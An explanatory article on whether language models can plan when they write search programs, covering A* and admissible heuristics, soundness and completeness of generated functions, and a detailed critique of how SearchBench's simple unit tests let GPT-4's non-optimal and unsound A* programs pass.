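# Unit-test pass rates on generated search code as a measure of planning in language models

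## Planning problems, search programs and unit tests

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that turns the present situation into a desired one. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least the 1960s, mostly by writing programs that search through possible sequences until one works. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can write out the plan itself or write a search program, which a computer then runs without further help from the model. Several research groups have tested whether models can plan by having them write search programs. They run the code against automatic checks called unit tests and on a collection of problems, and count the successes. Many of the best-known scores are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and models of about the same age.

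### States, actions and two short functions

A planning problem consists of a start state, a set of goal states and actions that change the state. The task is to find actions that lead from the start to a goal. artint.info's *3.2 State Spaces*, part of an online textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot. A state records where the robot is, which parcels it carries and where the other parcels are. The actions are moving, picking up and putting down. The state omits the colour of the floor because no action depends on it. The textbook's definition also assumes that each action has one known effect and that the current state is fully known. Where actions have costs, the task may be to find an optimal plan, which reaches a goal at the lowest total cost.

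The 24 Game, an arithmetic puzzle common in this research, is even simpler. The player gets four numbers and must combine them into 24. A state is the list of numbers still in play, and an action replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. One plan for [6, 6, 6, 6] adds two numbers at each step, giving [6, 6, 12], then [6, 18], then [24].

Most problems have too many states to list in advance, but two functions can replace the list. A successor function takes a state and returns every state reachable from it in one action. A goal test takes a state and returns true if it is a goal. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair that GPT-4 wrote for the 24 Game. The goal test is a single line that checks whether the list of remaining numbers holds exactly one number and that number is 24. The successor function, in fewer than twenty lines of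 Python, applies the arithmetic operations to every pair of numbers and returns each result together with the unused numbers.

### Three ways to search

Given a start state and these two functions, a standard algorithm can search for a solution. artint.info's *3.4 A Generic Searching Algorithm* describes the loop that most such algorithms share. The program keeps a collection of partial routes, the frontier, which at first contains only the start state. It repeatedly removes one route and applies the goal test to the state at the end. If the test returns true, the program returns that route. Otherwise it calls the successor function and adds one longer route to the frontier for each successor. If the frontier becomes empty, the problem has no solution. The algorithms differ in which route they remove next.

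Breadth-first search takes the oldest waiting route first, so it examines every shorter route before any longer one. The first solution it finds therefore has the fewest possible actions, but its memory use grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

Depth-first search always extends the path it added most recently, so it follows one line of actions to the end before backing up to the last untried alternative. This needs little memory, but the first solution it finds may be needlessly long, and the search may never stop. In one example from artint.info's *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*, a robot can travel from A to B to F and back to B, and a depth-first search follows that loop forever. Programmers usually prevent this by keeping a list of states already visited.

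Both methods ignore costs, and a plan with few actions can be an expensive one. The algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") takes costs into account. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it with a score for each state n:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route to n that the search has found so far. The other term, h(n), is a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. For a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination will do. The algorithm then has four steps:

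1. Mark the start state as open and compute its f.
2. Select the open state with the lowest f. In a tie, prefer a goal state.
3. If the selected state is a goal, stop and return the route to it.
4. Otherwise close the state, apply the successor function, compute f for each successor and mark the new ones as open. If the search has now found a cheaper route to a state that it closed earlier, reopen that state. Return to step 2.

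A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a lowest-cost route, provided that a route exists and every action costs at least some fixed positive amount. An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible but gives the search no guidance, while a better estimate can greatly reduce the work. In the delivery map in artint.info's *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, A* finds the lowest-cost route without exploring beyond location C, and would skip that region even if it contained thousands more locations.

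### A search by hand

A simple planning problem has four states: a start S, a goal G, and two intermediate states, A and B. Going from S to A costs 1 and from A to G costs 3, so the route through A costs 4. Going from S to B costs 2 and from B to G costs 1, so the route through B costs 3.

Suppose the heuristic gives h(A) = 1, h(B) = 1 and h(G) = 0. The true remaining costs are 3 from A and 1 from B, so neither estimate is too high and the heuristic is admissible. Now suppose h(B) = 5 and the other values stay the same.

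| Stage | With h(B) = 1 | With h(B) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand S | f(A) = 1 + 1 = 2; f(B) = 2 + 1 = 3 | f(A) = 1 + 1 = 2; f(B) = 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Select A, the lowest | G now has a route of cost 4, so f(G) = 4 | G now has a route of cost 4, so f(G) = 4 |
| Select the next lowest | B (3 against 4); G now has a route of cost 3, so f(G) = 3 | G (4 against 7); stop |
| Select the next lowest | G; stop | |
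| Result | S, B, G at cost 3 | S, A, G at cost 4 |

With the overestimate, A* never expands B. The program still runs without an error and returns a legal route to the goal. The route's only fault is that its cost is too high, which a checker can detect only by comparing it with 3, the cost of a better route.

The proof by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael shows where the guarantee fails. If A* is about to stop with a route that costs more than the cheapest one, some state on the cheapest route must still be open, and the search must already have reached it in the cheapest way. If h does not overestimate, the f of that state is no higher than the cost of the cheapest route, so A* would have selected it before the goal. In the example, the open state is B, whose f should be at most 3 but is 7 because of the bad estimate. *Admissibility and consistency*, a page of course notes from the University of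 Vermont, explains more generally that an inflated estimate makes a good route look expensive, so the search puts it off or skips it.

A program with an inadmissible heuristic can still return correct answers on some maps, which makes the fault hard to find by testing. Suppose the cost from A to G is 10 instead of 3, and h(B) is still 5. After the search expands A, f(G) is 11 and f(B) is 7, so it expands B next and returns the lowest-cost route. Someone who tested the program only on this second map would not find the fault.

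A program can also return a wrong cost even with a good heuristic. Suppose a programmer applies the goal test to each state as soon as the successor function produces it, although the algorithm requires waiting until the search selects that state. With h(B) = 1, the program expands S, then A, finds G among the successors of A and stops with the route of cost 4. The textbook warns against this shortcut for that reason. The mistake is easy to make, and it is harmless in a breadth-first search for the shortest plan.

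### Sound and complete functions

A correct algorithm is of little use if the successor function or the goal test is wrong, and those are the parts that depend on the particular puzzle. Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, a 2026 conference paper, define two ways for each function to be right. Write result(s, a) for the state that action a produces from state s. Then:

- The goal test is sound if it returns false for every state that is not a goal, and complete if it returns true for every state that is.
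- The successor function is sound if, for every state s, each pair of action and state that it returns is a genuine pair (a, result(s, a)). It is complete if it returns all such pairs.

In plainer terms, a sound function never lets in anything illegal, and a complete one never leaves out anything legal. (Computer scientists also apply both words to whole search algorithms, with a slightly different meaning.)

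The 24 Game provides simple examples of each failure. A goal test that accepts [24, 1] is unsound because one number is still unused, and a search that relies on it will stop too early and report an invalid solution. A goal test that rejects [24] is incomplete. A successor function that leads from [1, 1, 4, 6] to [6, 5] in one action is unsound because one action on four numbers must leave three.

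The successor function that Katz and colleagues print is incomplete by this definition. For each pair, it subtracts only the smaller number from the larger, so from [6, 4] it returns [2] but omits [-2], which Cao and colleagues count as a legal successor. The omission loses no solutions in this game, because any route to 24 through a negative number has an equivalent that uses the positive number instead, swapping addition and subtraction where necessary.

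If both functions are sound, every plan that the search returns is valid, even if the functions are incomplete. An empty frontier proves that the problem has no solution only if the functions are complete as well as sound. When they have both properties, breadth-first search returns a plan with the fewest actions, given enough time and memory.

### What the tests check

A person can check whether a generated function is sound by reading the code and reasoning about it. Researchers with hundreds of programs to check need an automatic method, so they use unit tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with a requirement. In this field, some requirements are much stricter than others.

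The weakest unit test checks only that the code runs without crashing. The next weakest checks that the output has the right type, such as a list of numbers where the puzzle calls for one. In *Navigating the Labyrinth*, Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used only these two kinds of check to screen A* programs for their SearchBench collection of puzzles. The program with h(B) = 5 would pass both, as would a program that returned a list of random moves in the right format.

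A more demanding test compares the output with a known answer. For the 24 Game, Cao and colleagues require that the goal test return true for [24] and false for [24, 1], and that the successors of [6, 4] include [24], [2] and [-2]. They also use a quick check, which they call a partial soundness test, that rejects some obviously illegal state changes but misses others. In this game it checks that each successor has one fewer number than the state before it. A function that added 6 and 4 and got 11 would pass, because the resulting list would still have the right length.

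Tests with known answers can prove that a function is wrong but not that it is right, because it may still fail on an untested state. Cao and colleagues say that passing every test guarantees neither soundness nor completeness.

A validator checks the finished plan rather than the code. It follows the actions one by one from the start state to see whether each is legal and whether the last one reaches a goal. For some puzzles, Cao and colleagues could use an existing program, VAL, which checks plans in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard formal language for describing planning problems). A validator of this kind would accept the route of cost 4 in the hand-worked example, because rejecting it requires knowing the cost of the best plan. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues compute that cost with their own A* program, which uses a provably admissible heuristic. They grade a plan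 as feasible if it obeys the rules, correct if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if it does so at the lowest cost.

### Pass rate and solve rate

These checks produce two different scores. A pass rate is the share of generated programs, or of individual tests, that pass. Research on generated code usually reports this score, and *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) lists it among the standard measures. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval set of programming exercises, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. It also refines pass@k, a measure that allows a model several attempts. A solve rate is the share of problem instances (particular cases of a puzzle, such as the 24 Game with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6) for which the generated program returns a valid solution. Papers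 on planning often report the solve rate as "accuracy". Cao and colleagues also require the shortest plan on puzzles where length matters.

In ordinary programming exercises, passing the tests is the task, so the distinction between the two hardly arises. In planning, they can differ completely. In one of Cao and colleagues' trials, a program for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, passed its unit tests but solved none of the instances. Conversely, the printed successor function for the 24 Game would fail a test that demands [-2], although a search that uses it misses no solution. Katz and colleagues point out that correct functions must solve every instance, given enough computing time, but a program that solves every instance in a collection may still contain an error that none of them triggers.

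### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

Either score also depends on the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes anything. A prompt may contain in-context examples, which are solved problems for the model to imitate, with or without the working shown. Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the original form, in which the examples in the prompt show the steps that lead to each answer. A later version drops the examples and just asks for step-by-step reasoning. When the answer is a program, the reasoning can go in the comments, lines that explain the code to human readers and that the computer skips. The examples in the SearchBench prompts are whole A* programs for other puzzles, with such comments throughout.

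Prompts with and without written reasoning have become harder to compare since GPT-4. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances. The models still wrote long answers about a third of the time, and long answers in the study often contained reasoning. The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users cannot switch this off. A 2024 score for a prompt "without chain-of-thought" may therefore have no direct equivalent among current models.

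### What a passing program is evidence of

A search program that passes its tests may show little about the model's ability to plan, because the computer does the exploring and backtracking after the model has finished writing. Thought of Search even used a ready-made search algorithm, and GPT-4 wrote only the rules of the puzzle, as two functions. SearchBench requires the model to write the A* search and its heuristic as well, but A* was published in 1968 and a model may have memorized it.

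Researchers use these programs for different purposes. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues present SearchBench as a test of reasoning. They argue that writing A* for an unfamiliar puzzle takes "a kind of abstract reasoning", because the strategy has to work for any state the search might reach. Katz and colleagues want an efficient and reliable way to solve planning problems, and they favor generated code because the model does not have to do the search itself.

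## SearchBench: A* programs screened by three simple tests

SearchBench, by Borazjanizadeh and colleagues, contains 1,107 puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 1% of them by reasoning in text and 57.1% by writing A* programs, which the researchers screened with three simple unit tests. The study first appeared in June 2024. Later revisions, the last in September 2025, added newer models, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the study in 2026.

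The 57.1% includes every plan that reached the goal, but the puzzles require an optimal plan, and only half of those plans were optimal. For four of the 11 puzzle types, GPT-4's program returned correct plans but never an optimal one. The code in the paper's appendix suggests why this happened and why the tests did not prevent it.

### Familiar puzzles with altered rules

The researchers started from well-known puzzles and changed the rules, so that a model could not simply repeat a solution from its training data. The 11 types fall into five categories, with about 100 instances of each type:

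- Puzzles: a sliding-tile game in which the numbers must end in descending order, and a version with letters in which the blank moves only diagonally.
- Subset sum: picking coins that add up to a target at the lowest tax, and filling buckets to exact levels with jugs of fixed sizes.
- Sorting: arranging coloured balls in tubes, and arranging blocks in stacks where the cost of a move depends on the stack that receives the block.
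- Pathfinding: driving through a city with a stop in every district, crossing a park of trampolines with a set number of diagonal jumps, and visiting two cities exactly twice each on a map of one-way roads.
- Under-determined systems: filling the gaps in a grid of numbers so that certain lines have given sums, and filling a grid so that every row and column steadily rises or falls.

In the easiest of the coin puzzles, the model gets a list of 25 coins and must choose some that add up to 208. Each coin carries a tax that has little to do with its value (a 16 costs 2 in tax and a 17 costs 16), and the total tax should be as low as possible. A coin that is smaller than the one before it must be even, and any other coin must be odd.

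One legal answer is 5, 5, 19, 16, 65, 64, 16, 12, 4, 2. It is feasible because it uses only coins from the list and follows the odd-and-even rule. It is correct because the coins add up to 208. Their total tax is 44, and the answer is optimal only if no other legal answer has a lower tax. To check that, the researchers wrote a reference A* program for each type of puzzle.

The *Dataset Card for SearchBench* lists the data stored with each instance: an optimal plan, its cost, the reference program's running time, and the data for separate functions that check feasibility and correctness. Every instance has a solution. The optimal plans range from 4 to 46 actions, and some states have more than 100 successors. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which failed to finish some of the easiest instances within 12 hours. Their A* programs solved half of all instances in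 less than a tenth of a second and the slowest one in about ten minutes.

### Five prompts for one map

The researchers asked for plans in five ways and print GPT-4's answer to each prompt for one of the map puzzles. The map has ten cities joined by one-way roads. The traveller starts in city U and must visit A and X exactly twice each, passing through any other city at most once. The answer should be the shortest such route, written as a list that includes the starting city.

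The simplest prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in text. GPT-4 answered U, L, O, A, X, A, X, but there is no road from X to A. Another text prompt added four solved puzzles, one from each of the other categories, with their intermediate states written out. With that prompt, GPT-4's route went from Y to Q, although none of the roads it had just listed out of Y led to Q.

In the plain-code condition, the prompt contained no examples and asked for a Python program with comments explaining the steps. GPT-4 wrote a depth-first search that collected only routes with no repeated city. The program then searched those routes for one that visited A and X twice each, found none, and crashed.

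The A* prompt contained four commented A* programs, one from each of the other categories. GPT-4 imitated the format, and its program returned L, O, A, X. The route leaves out the starting city. It also ends too soon, because the program counts visits to A and X together and stops at two instead of four. The researchers' checker graded the answer feasible but not correct.

The last method, Multi-Stage-Multi-Try (MSMT), used the same four example programs and added the unit tests. Its program found an optimal route (U, L, O, A, X, Y, A, X) and ran slightly faster than the reference program on this map.

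### How MSMT selects a program

MSMT has a stage for writing a general search program and a stage for filling in the details of each instance. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes a program in two parts. One function contains the A* search for the type of puzzle, and another contains the data of one instance, such as the list of coins.
2. A script runs the program and applies three tests. The code must run, it must return a list, and the elements of the list must have the type that the puzzle specifies.
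3. If the program fails a test, the model writes a new one, until one passes or the allowed attempts run out.
4. For each instance, the model then sees the search function that passed and writes only a new data function. The script runs the two together, and the checkers grade the plan.

An A* program that passes the test for returning a list has usually found a sequence of actions that ends in a state its own goal test accepts. A program that runs out of states to explore normally returns Python's "None", which is not a list, so it fails. Such a program must contain an error, because every SearchBench puzzle has a solution. A program that never finishes also fails.

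None of the tests checks whether that goal test is correct, whether the actions are legal or whether the plan is optimal. For the coin puzzle, [3, 3, 3] would pass, although the list of coins contains no 3. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues call the tests simple and say that others could use more detailed ones.

GPT-4's first programs for the water jugs, the traffic map and the magic square (the grid with given sums) passed the tests. It needed three attempts for the blocks, four for the trampolines, five for the map of one-way roads, and 13 for the grid of rising and falling numbers. Passing quickly did not mean a program was sound, since neither the jug program nor the magic-square program led to any optimal plans.

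### Scores from 2023 and 2024 models

When GPT-4 answered in text without examples, it gave a correct plan for fewer than 1% of the instances, and fewer than 9% of its answers obeyed the rules. With examples, it gave a correct plan for 1.4%. Writing plain code raised the correct rate to 11.7%, A* prompting raised it to about 17%, and MSMT raised it to 57.1%. With MSMT, GPT-4 found an optimal plan for 28.6% of all instances.

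Borazjanizadeh and colleagues explain the largest jump, from 17% to 57.1%, by the kinds of failure that the tests remove. A* programs are longer than the greedy, breadth-first or depth-first programs that GPT-4 tended to write unprompted, so more of them failed to run. However, fewer returned plans that broke the rules. With MSMT there were far fewer crashes, timeouts, unfinished programs and answers of the wrong type. MSMT introduced the tests and the two-part layout at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

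These figures are now dated, since the newest model in the study is o1-preview, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. It solved 18.6% of the instances in text and 38.2% in code. Both scores are much higher than GPT-4's without MSMT, but GPT-4 with MSMT did better than o1-preview did in code. Weaker models gained less from MSMT. The 2024 version of the study included Code Llama, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters. The A* examples hardly helped it, and MSMT raised only its share of feasible plans.

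Harder instances lowered GPT-4's scores only moderately. The researchers point out that easy and hard instances need the same A* program and differ only in the data, so a model that can write the program for one needs to do little more to solve the other.

### Results by type of puzzle

The averages hide large differences between puzzles. Each cell below gives GPT-4's feasible, correct and optimal rates, in that order, as percentages of instances.

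| Puzzle | Plain code | A* prompting | MSMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles, numbers | 3 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 60 / 60 | 76 / 68 / 68 |
| Sliding tiles, words | 5 / 5 / 5 | 24 / 23 / 21 | 66 / 65 / 65 |
| Colour sorting | 17 / 1 / 1 | 41 / 35 / 6 | 91 / 91 / 0 |
| Restricted sorting | 32 / 0 / 0 | 43 / 0 / 0 | 66 / 0 / 0 |
| Water jugs | 7 / 7 / 6 | 8 / 8 / 0 | 95 / 95 / 0 |
| Taxed coins | 2 / 1 / 0 | 31 / 31 / 0 | 95 / 95 / 0 |
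| Traffic | 65 / 50 / 13 | 24 / 5 / 5 | 65 / 60 / 60 |
| Trampolines | 27 / 27 / 22 | 51 / 4 / 4 | 57 / 53 / 46 |
| Map of one-way roads | 29 / 28 / 1 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 55 / 51 / 45 |
| Magic square | 3 / 1 / 0 | 8 / 5 / 0 | 14 / 14 / 0 |
| Rising and falling grid | 15 / 2 / 0 | 17 / 9 / 8 | 27 / 27 / 27 |

With MSMT, the optimal rate for a problem type is usually either equal to the correct rate or zero. All the correct plans for the sliding tiles, the traffic map and the rising and falling grid were optimal, but none were for colour sorting, water jugs, taxed coins and magic squares. These last four types account for nearly all of the gap between 57.1% correct and 28.6% optimal. The pattern would make sense if all instances of a type shared one search function, because a fault in that function would affect all of them.

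### Heuristics that overestimate

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues do not analyse these four programs, and the explanation that follows is an inference from the printed code. In each of the four, the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost, the same fault as h(B) = 5 in the hand-worked example. The calculation is possible for the instance with which each program was printed:

| Puzzle | What GPT-4's heuristic adds up | Estimate at the start | True lowest cost |
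|---|---|---|---|
| Taxed coins | Value still missing from the target | 208 | 44 or less |
| Water jugs | Litres still missing from the buckets | 914 | 46 or less |
| Colour sorting | Misplaced balls, counted several times | 28 | 19 or less |
| Magic square | Amounts missing from three lines | 288 | 276 or less |

The coin program should estimate the tax still to pay, but it uses the value of the coins still to choose. At the start, its estimate is 208. The tax on the ten coins listed earlier is only 44, and even the tax on all 25 coins would be 165.

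The jug program also mixes up its units, measuring a plan's length in actions but its heuristic in litres. A single action can add 136 litres. The three buckets need 914 litres in total, while the longest optimal plan in SearchBench has 46 actions.

For colour sorting, GPT-4 reasonably tried to count the balls in the wrong tube, but its program mistakenly repeats the count for every ball in the tube. Two misplaced balls in a tube of four therefore add 8 to the estimate instead of 2. The estimate for the printed instance is 28, but a worked example in the researchers' text prompt solves the same arrangement in 19 moves.

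The magic-square heuristic adds up the amounts still missing from a row, a column and a diagonal. All three lines cross the middle square, so the program counts the number there three times, although the plan's true cost includes it only once. Let c be the number in the middle and g the number in the bottom right corner, which lies on none of the three lines. The seven missing numbers add up to 288 − 2c + g. In this instance c must be at least 30 and g can be at most 48, so the true cost cannot exceed 276.

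GPT-4 wrote comments in all four programs claiming that the heuristic is admissible. In the jug program, it wrote that filling a bucket reduces the estimate by exactly 1, the cost of the action, but the code below that comment subtracts an amount in litres.

Two of the programs have another fault that could keep them from finding the best plan. After choosing a coin, the coin program deletes every coin of the same value from the list, so it could never find the ten-coin answer above, which uses two 5s and two 16s. The colour-sorting program fixes in advance which colour belongs in which tube. The rules allow any arrangement with one colour per tube, so its goal test rejects some valid goals, perhaps including the nearest one. Correcting the heuristics would therefore not necessarily have made these two programs optimal.

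The zeros do not seem to come from one program per puzzle type that happened to fail, because with A* prompting GPT-4 wrote a complete program for each instance. Those programs solved 31% of the coin puzzles but never found the lowest tax. Only plain code ever found a shortest plan for the water jugs, and it did so for 6% of them. A likely reason is that some of the plain-code programs used breadth-first search, which needs no heuristic.

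An inflated heuristic may have helped GPT-4's programs pass. It makes A* behave more like a greedy search, which expands whichever state seems closest to the goal and often finds a plan quickly. With an admissible heuristic, the coin program might have had to examine far more combinations, perhaps too many to finish within the time limit. This is a conjecture, since the study includes no run with repaired heuristics. But the three tests require a program to finish and do not check whether its plan is optimal.

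The researchers could easily have added a test for this fault. They already had the lowest cost for every instance and could have compared it with the cost of the plan each program returned in the first stage. A faulty program might still find the lowest-cost plan for a single instance by luck, but the results suggest that this was rare for these four puzzles. It is less clear whether GPT-4 would have written an optimal program if the script had kept rejecting non-optimal ones.

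### Plans that never reach the goal

The problem is different in restricted sorting, where 66% of the plans with MSMT were feasible but none was correct, so the program returned legal moves that did not complete the task. Here too, the printed code contains an explanation that the researchers do not give.

In this puzzle, every stack must finish either empty or with a complete set of blocks of one shade, which is three blocks in the printed instance. GPT-4's goal test checks only that no stack contains more than one shade. It would accept two red blocks in one stack and the third in another, so it is unsound. The search would also tend to stop there, because moving the last block would add to the cost. The unit tests cannot detect this error, since an unfinished list of moves has the same type as a finished one. Running the existing correctness checker on one plan would probably have exposed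 it.

The program has another error that is harder to reconcile with the published score. The puzzle lists the top block of each stack first, but the program removes the last block in the list, which is the bottom one. If a player followed such a plan with the real stacks, some moves would pick up a different block from the one the program removed, and might put a green block on a yellow one. A strict checker should reject such plans. The code does not make clear how 66% of the plans came to count as feasible.

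### Routes without a starting point

The A* examples made GPT-4 worse at the pathfinding puzzles. Plain code solved 50% of the traffic instances, while A* prompting solved 5%. The rates were 27% and 4% for the trampolines, and 28% and 0% for the map of one-way roads.

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues found that GPT-4's plain code for these puzzles mostly used depth-first search. Depth-first search is simpler to write than A*, with fewer places to make a mistake, but it does not look for an optimal route. The results in the table are consistent with this for two of the three puzzles. Plain code found an optimal route for 13% of the traffic instances and 1% of the maps of one-way roads, far below its correct rates. The trampoline puzzle is an exception, with a correct route for 27% of instances and an optimal one for 22%.

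To see where the A* programs went wrong, the researchers read 50 of them by hand. All 50 had returned a plan that was not optimal. They came from the three pathfinding puzzles and from two puzzles in the sliding-tile category, where A* prompting had helped most. The researchers divided the work of writing an A* program into seven subtasks and recorded how often GPT-4's reasoning was right for each, ignoring plain coding errors:

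| Subtask | Pathfinding | Sliding tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the start state | 47% | 100% |
| Setting up the goal state | 74% | 20% |
| Recording the path or actions | 13% | 70% |
| Deciding when to stop | 70% | 100% |
| Going through the successor states | 57% | 100% |
| Generating a new state | 87% | 100% |
| Writing a suitable heuristic | 93% | 60% |

In pathfinding, GPT-4 was weakest at recording the route, which it did correctly in only 13% of the programs. Often the program left the starting position out of the list, as in the answer L, O, A, X. The researchers say the resulting plans were feasible, because every recorded step was legal, but incorrect. That fits the trampoline results for A* prompting, where 51% of the plans were feasible and 4% were correct. Omitting the start is a smaller mistake than failing to search at all, but it prevented most of GPT-4's possible successes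 on that puzzle.

For the sliding-tile puzzle, the most common mistake was in the goal state, which was correct in 20% of the programs. The researchers suggest that the altered rules caused this error. The numbers end in ascending order in the standard game but in descending order in SearchBench.

These percentages come from small numbers of programs that had already failed, so they do not measure how often GPT-4 handles each subtask correctly in general. The 93% for pathfinding heuristics does not extend to the coins, jugs, coloured balls or magic squares, which were not in the sample. A good heuristic is easy to find in pathfinding. For the traffic map, GPT-4's program counts the rows and columns between the car and its destination, and since every step takes at least one minute, the estimate can never be too high.

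The unit tests did not detect missing starting positions either, because a route without its first city is still a list of city names. MSMT nevertheless raised the correct rate for traffic from 5% to 60% and for the trampolines from 4% to 53%. The printed programs for the trampolines and the map of one-way roads show one way the rates could have risen. In the first stage, both programs began with an empty route. When GPT-4 rewrote the data function for the harder instances, it put the starting position into the route, which corrected the fault.

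### Running times

With A* prompting, GPT-4's correct programs took on average 213 times as long as the reference program, and with plain code they took 900 times as long. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's heuristics guided the search less efficiently than their own. Programs this slow could still succeed because the time limit was between 2,200 and 3,200 seconds, depending on the puzzle, and the reference program typically needed a fraction of a second.

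The two averages, 900 and 213, include only programs that returned a correct plan. Based on the rates in the table, more than four-fifths of plain code's successes were in pathfinding, compared with about one-twentieth of the successes with A* prompting. The averages therefore come largely from different puzzles and don't compare the methods fairly.

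## What the comments and the prompt's structure contributed

SearchBench's A* prompt contains four example programs with long comments, which Borazjanizadeh and colleagues think help GPT-4 reason about a new puzzle. Their results cannot confirm this, because every prompt that asked for code also encouraged comments. The A* prompt also differed from the plain-code prompt in several other ways, and MSMT changed several more things. Experiments on other tasks give some idea of what the comments may have contributed.

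### An argument inside a program

One of the example programs solves this board from the sliding-tile puzzle:

| | Start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 55, 43, 17 | 97, 55, 43 |
| Middle row | 97, 35, 9 | 35, 25, 17 |
| Bottom row | 12, 25, empty | 12, 9, empty |

The heuristic adds up each tile's Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the tile and its goal position. Tile 9 has to go down one row and left one column, so its distance is 2. Tile 12 is already in place, and the other six tiles are each one square away, so the estimate is 8.

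In the comments above this code, the researchers give two arguments for the heuristic. The first is meant to show that it is admissible. In the real puzzle a tile can only change places with the empty square, but the researchers imagine an easier puzzle in which any two tiles can change places. Dropping a rule never increases the minimum number of moves, so the minimum for the easier puzzle can't exceed the minimum for the real one. This is a standard way to find heuristics, but here the argument fails. A swap moves two tiles at once and can reduce the total distance by 2, so the easier puzzle can take fewer moves than the sum of the distances. On this board the heuristic gives 8, but six swaps are enough: 97 with 35, 97 with 9, 9 with 25, and then 97 with 17, 43 and 55 in turn.

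The argument would work with a different, easier puzzle in which a tile can slide onto an occupied square. Each tile could then move independently, and the total number of moves would equal the sum of the distances.

The second argument is that the heuristic is consistent, which means that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action costs. For every state n and every successor m, with c(n, m) as the cost of the action between them:

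h(n) ≤ c(n, m) + h(m)

The researchers point out that moving a tile one square adds 1 to the solution's length and brings the tile at most one square closer to its goal. This is correct, since a real move shifts only one numbered tile. It also proves that the heuristic is admissible, which the first argument did not. The estimate must fall from 8 to 0, by at most 1 per move, so any solution needs at least eight moves. The text prompt includes an eight-move solution to this same board.

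The same program correctly leaves the empty square out of the sum. Every move shifts the empty square as well as a tile, so counting both could lower the estimate by 2 in a single move. A smaller comment in the code wrongly attributes the omission to Python being unable to compare a number with the symbol for the empty square, which it can do. Someone who believed the comment might "fix" the comparison and make the heuristic inadmissible.

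### An example with a faulty heuristic

In the water-jug example, the heuristic itself is wrong. It simulates filling each bucket, using the largest jug that fits, and counts the pours. The researchers say in a comment that this can never overestimate the number of pours needed, because each step adds as much water as possible.

Suppose a bucket should hold 268 litres and already contains 146. One pour from the 122-litre jug would reach the target. But the code accepts a jug only if the total stays below the target, so it rejects this jug, counts the 72-litre and 41-litre jugs instead, and returns 2. Allowing the total to equal the target would correct this case, but the largest-first rule would still fail in others. For a bucket that is 244 litres short, it counts three pours (133, 72 and 38), although two pours of 122 litres would fill the bucket.

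The program also adds each successor to the frontier with the wrong estimate, using the one for the state it has just left instead of the one for the successor.

GPT-4 received this example, including its claim of admissibility, in the prompt for the map of one-way roads. GPT-4 cannot have based its own faulty heuristics for the jugs and the taxed coins on it, because the examples in a prompt always came from other categories of puzzle. Still, it shows that even experts can write a wrong heuristic with a confident comment.

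### How comments might work as reasoning

A language model writes from left to right, so a comment it writes before a line of code can influence that line. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues rely on this. They expect the commented examples to make the model write similar comments, which then serve as "CoT reasoning for the generated A*". They say this should help the model turn the puzzle into a graph, design the steps of the search and decide whether the heuristic is admissible.

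The example comments are an odd guide to that last task. They state the heuristic and assert that it is admissible and consistent before giving reasons, and they include no alternative or rejected heuristics. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, distinguish a reasoning process, which may include alternatives and corrections, from a description of the finished solution. SearchBench's comments are closer to such a description, so a model that imitates them may learn to justify a heuristic it has already chosen.

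GPT-4 copied a good deal from the sliding-tile example into its MSMT program for the map of one-way roads. It described the start city and the destinations as "3x3 tuples", which makes no sense for a map. Above the goal test, it copied a comment that a simple equality check is enough, but the line below checks whether a list is empty. It also copied a typing error, "he heuristic" for "the heuristic". The program still found an optimal route.

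GPT-4 also adapted one comment sensibly. Its heuristic for the map counts the required visits still to make. GPT-4 wrote that this ignores the road network and assumes the traveller can go straight to any remaining city. The same form of argument fails for the sliding tiles, but it is valid here because one move can complete at most one visit.

GPT-4's plain-code and A* programs for the same map both failed. GPT-4 had correctly written in the comments of both programs that each destination needs two visits, but neither program could return a route that visits each destination twice.

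The three programs show that a reader can't use a correct comment as evidence that the code is correct, or a meaningless comment as evidence that it fails. Three programs are too few to show how often comments and code disagree.

### Several changes at once

The plain-code prompt called for comments on "the steps taken", while the A* prompt called for the rationale behind each line. This difference may matter because most of GPT-4's plain-code comments were only labels, such as one marking where the road map is defined. But the A* prompt also named the algorithm and included examples, so comparing the two prompts measures the combined effect of all these differences.

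MSMT changed the instructions again and added the tests, the retries, the two-part layout and the shared search function. Its second-stage prompt also included a complete data function for another instance of the same puzzle, with a warning to replace its values.

Separating these influences would take a series of smaller comparisons:

| Possible influence | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Comments in the examples | The A* prompt with and without them |
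| Comments that GPT-4 writes | The A* prompt with a request for comments, and with a request for bare code |
| The examples | The A* prompt with and without the four programs |
| The algorithm | Examples that use A*, and examples that use breadth-first search |
| Tests and retries | A* prompting with and without MSMT's tests and number of attempts |
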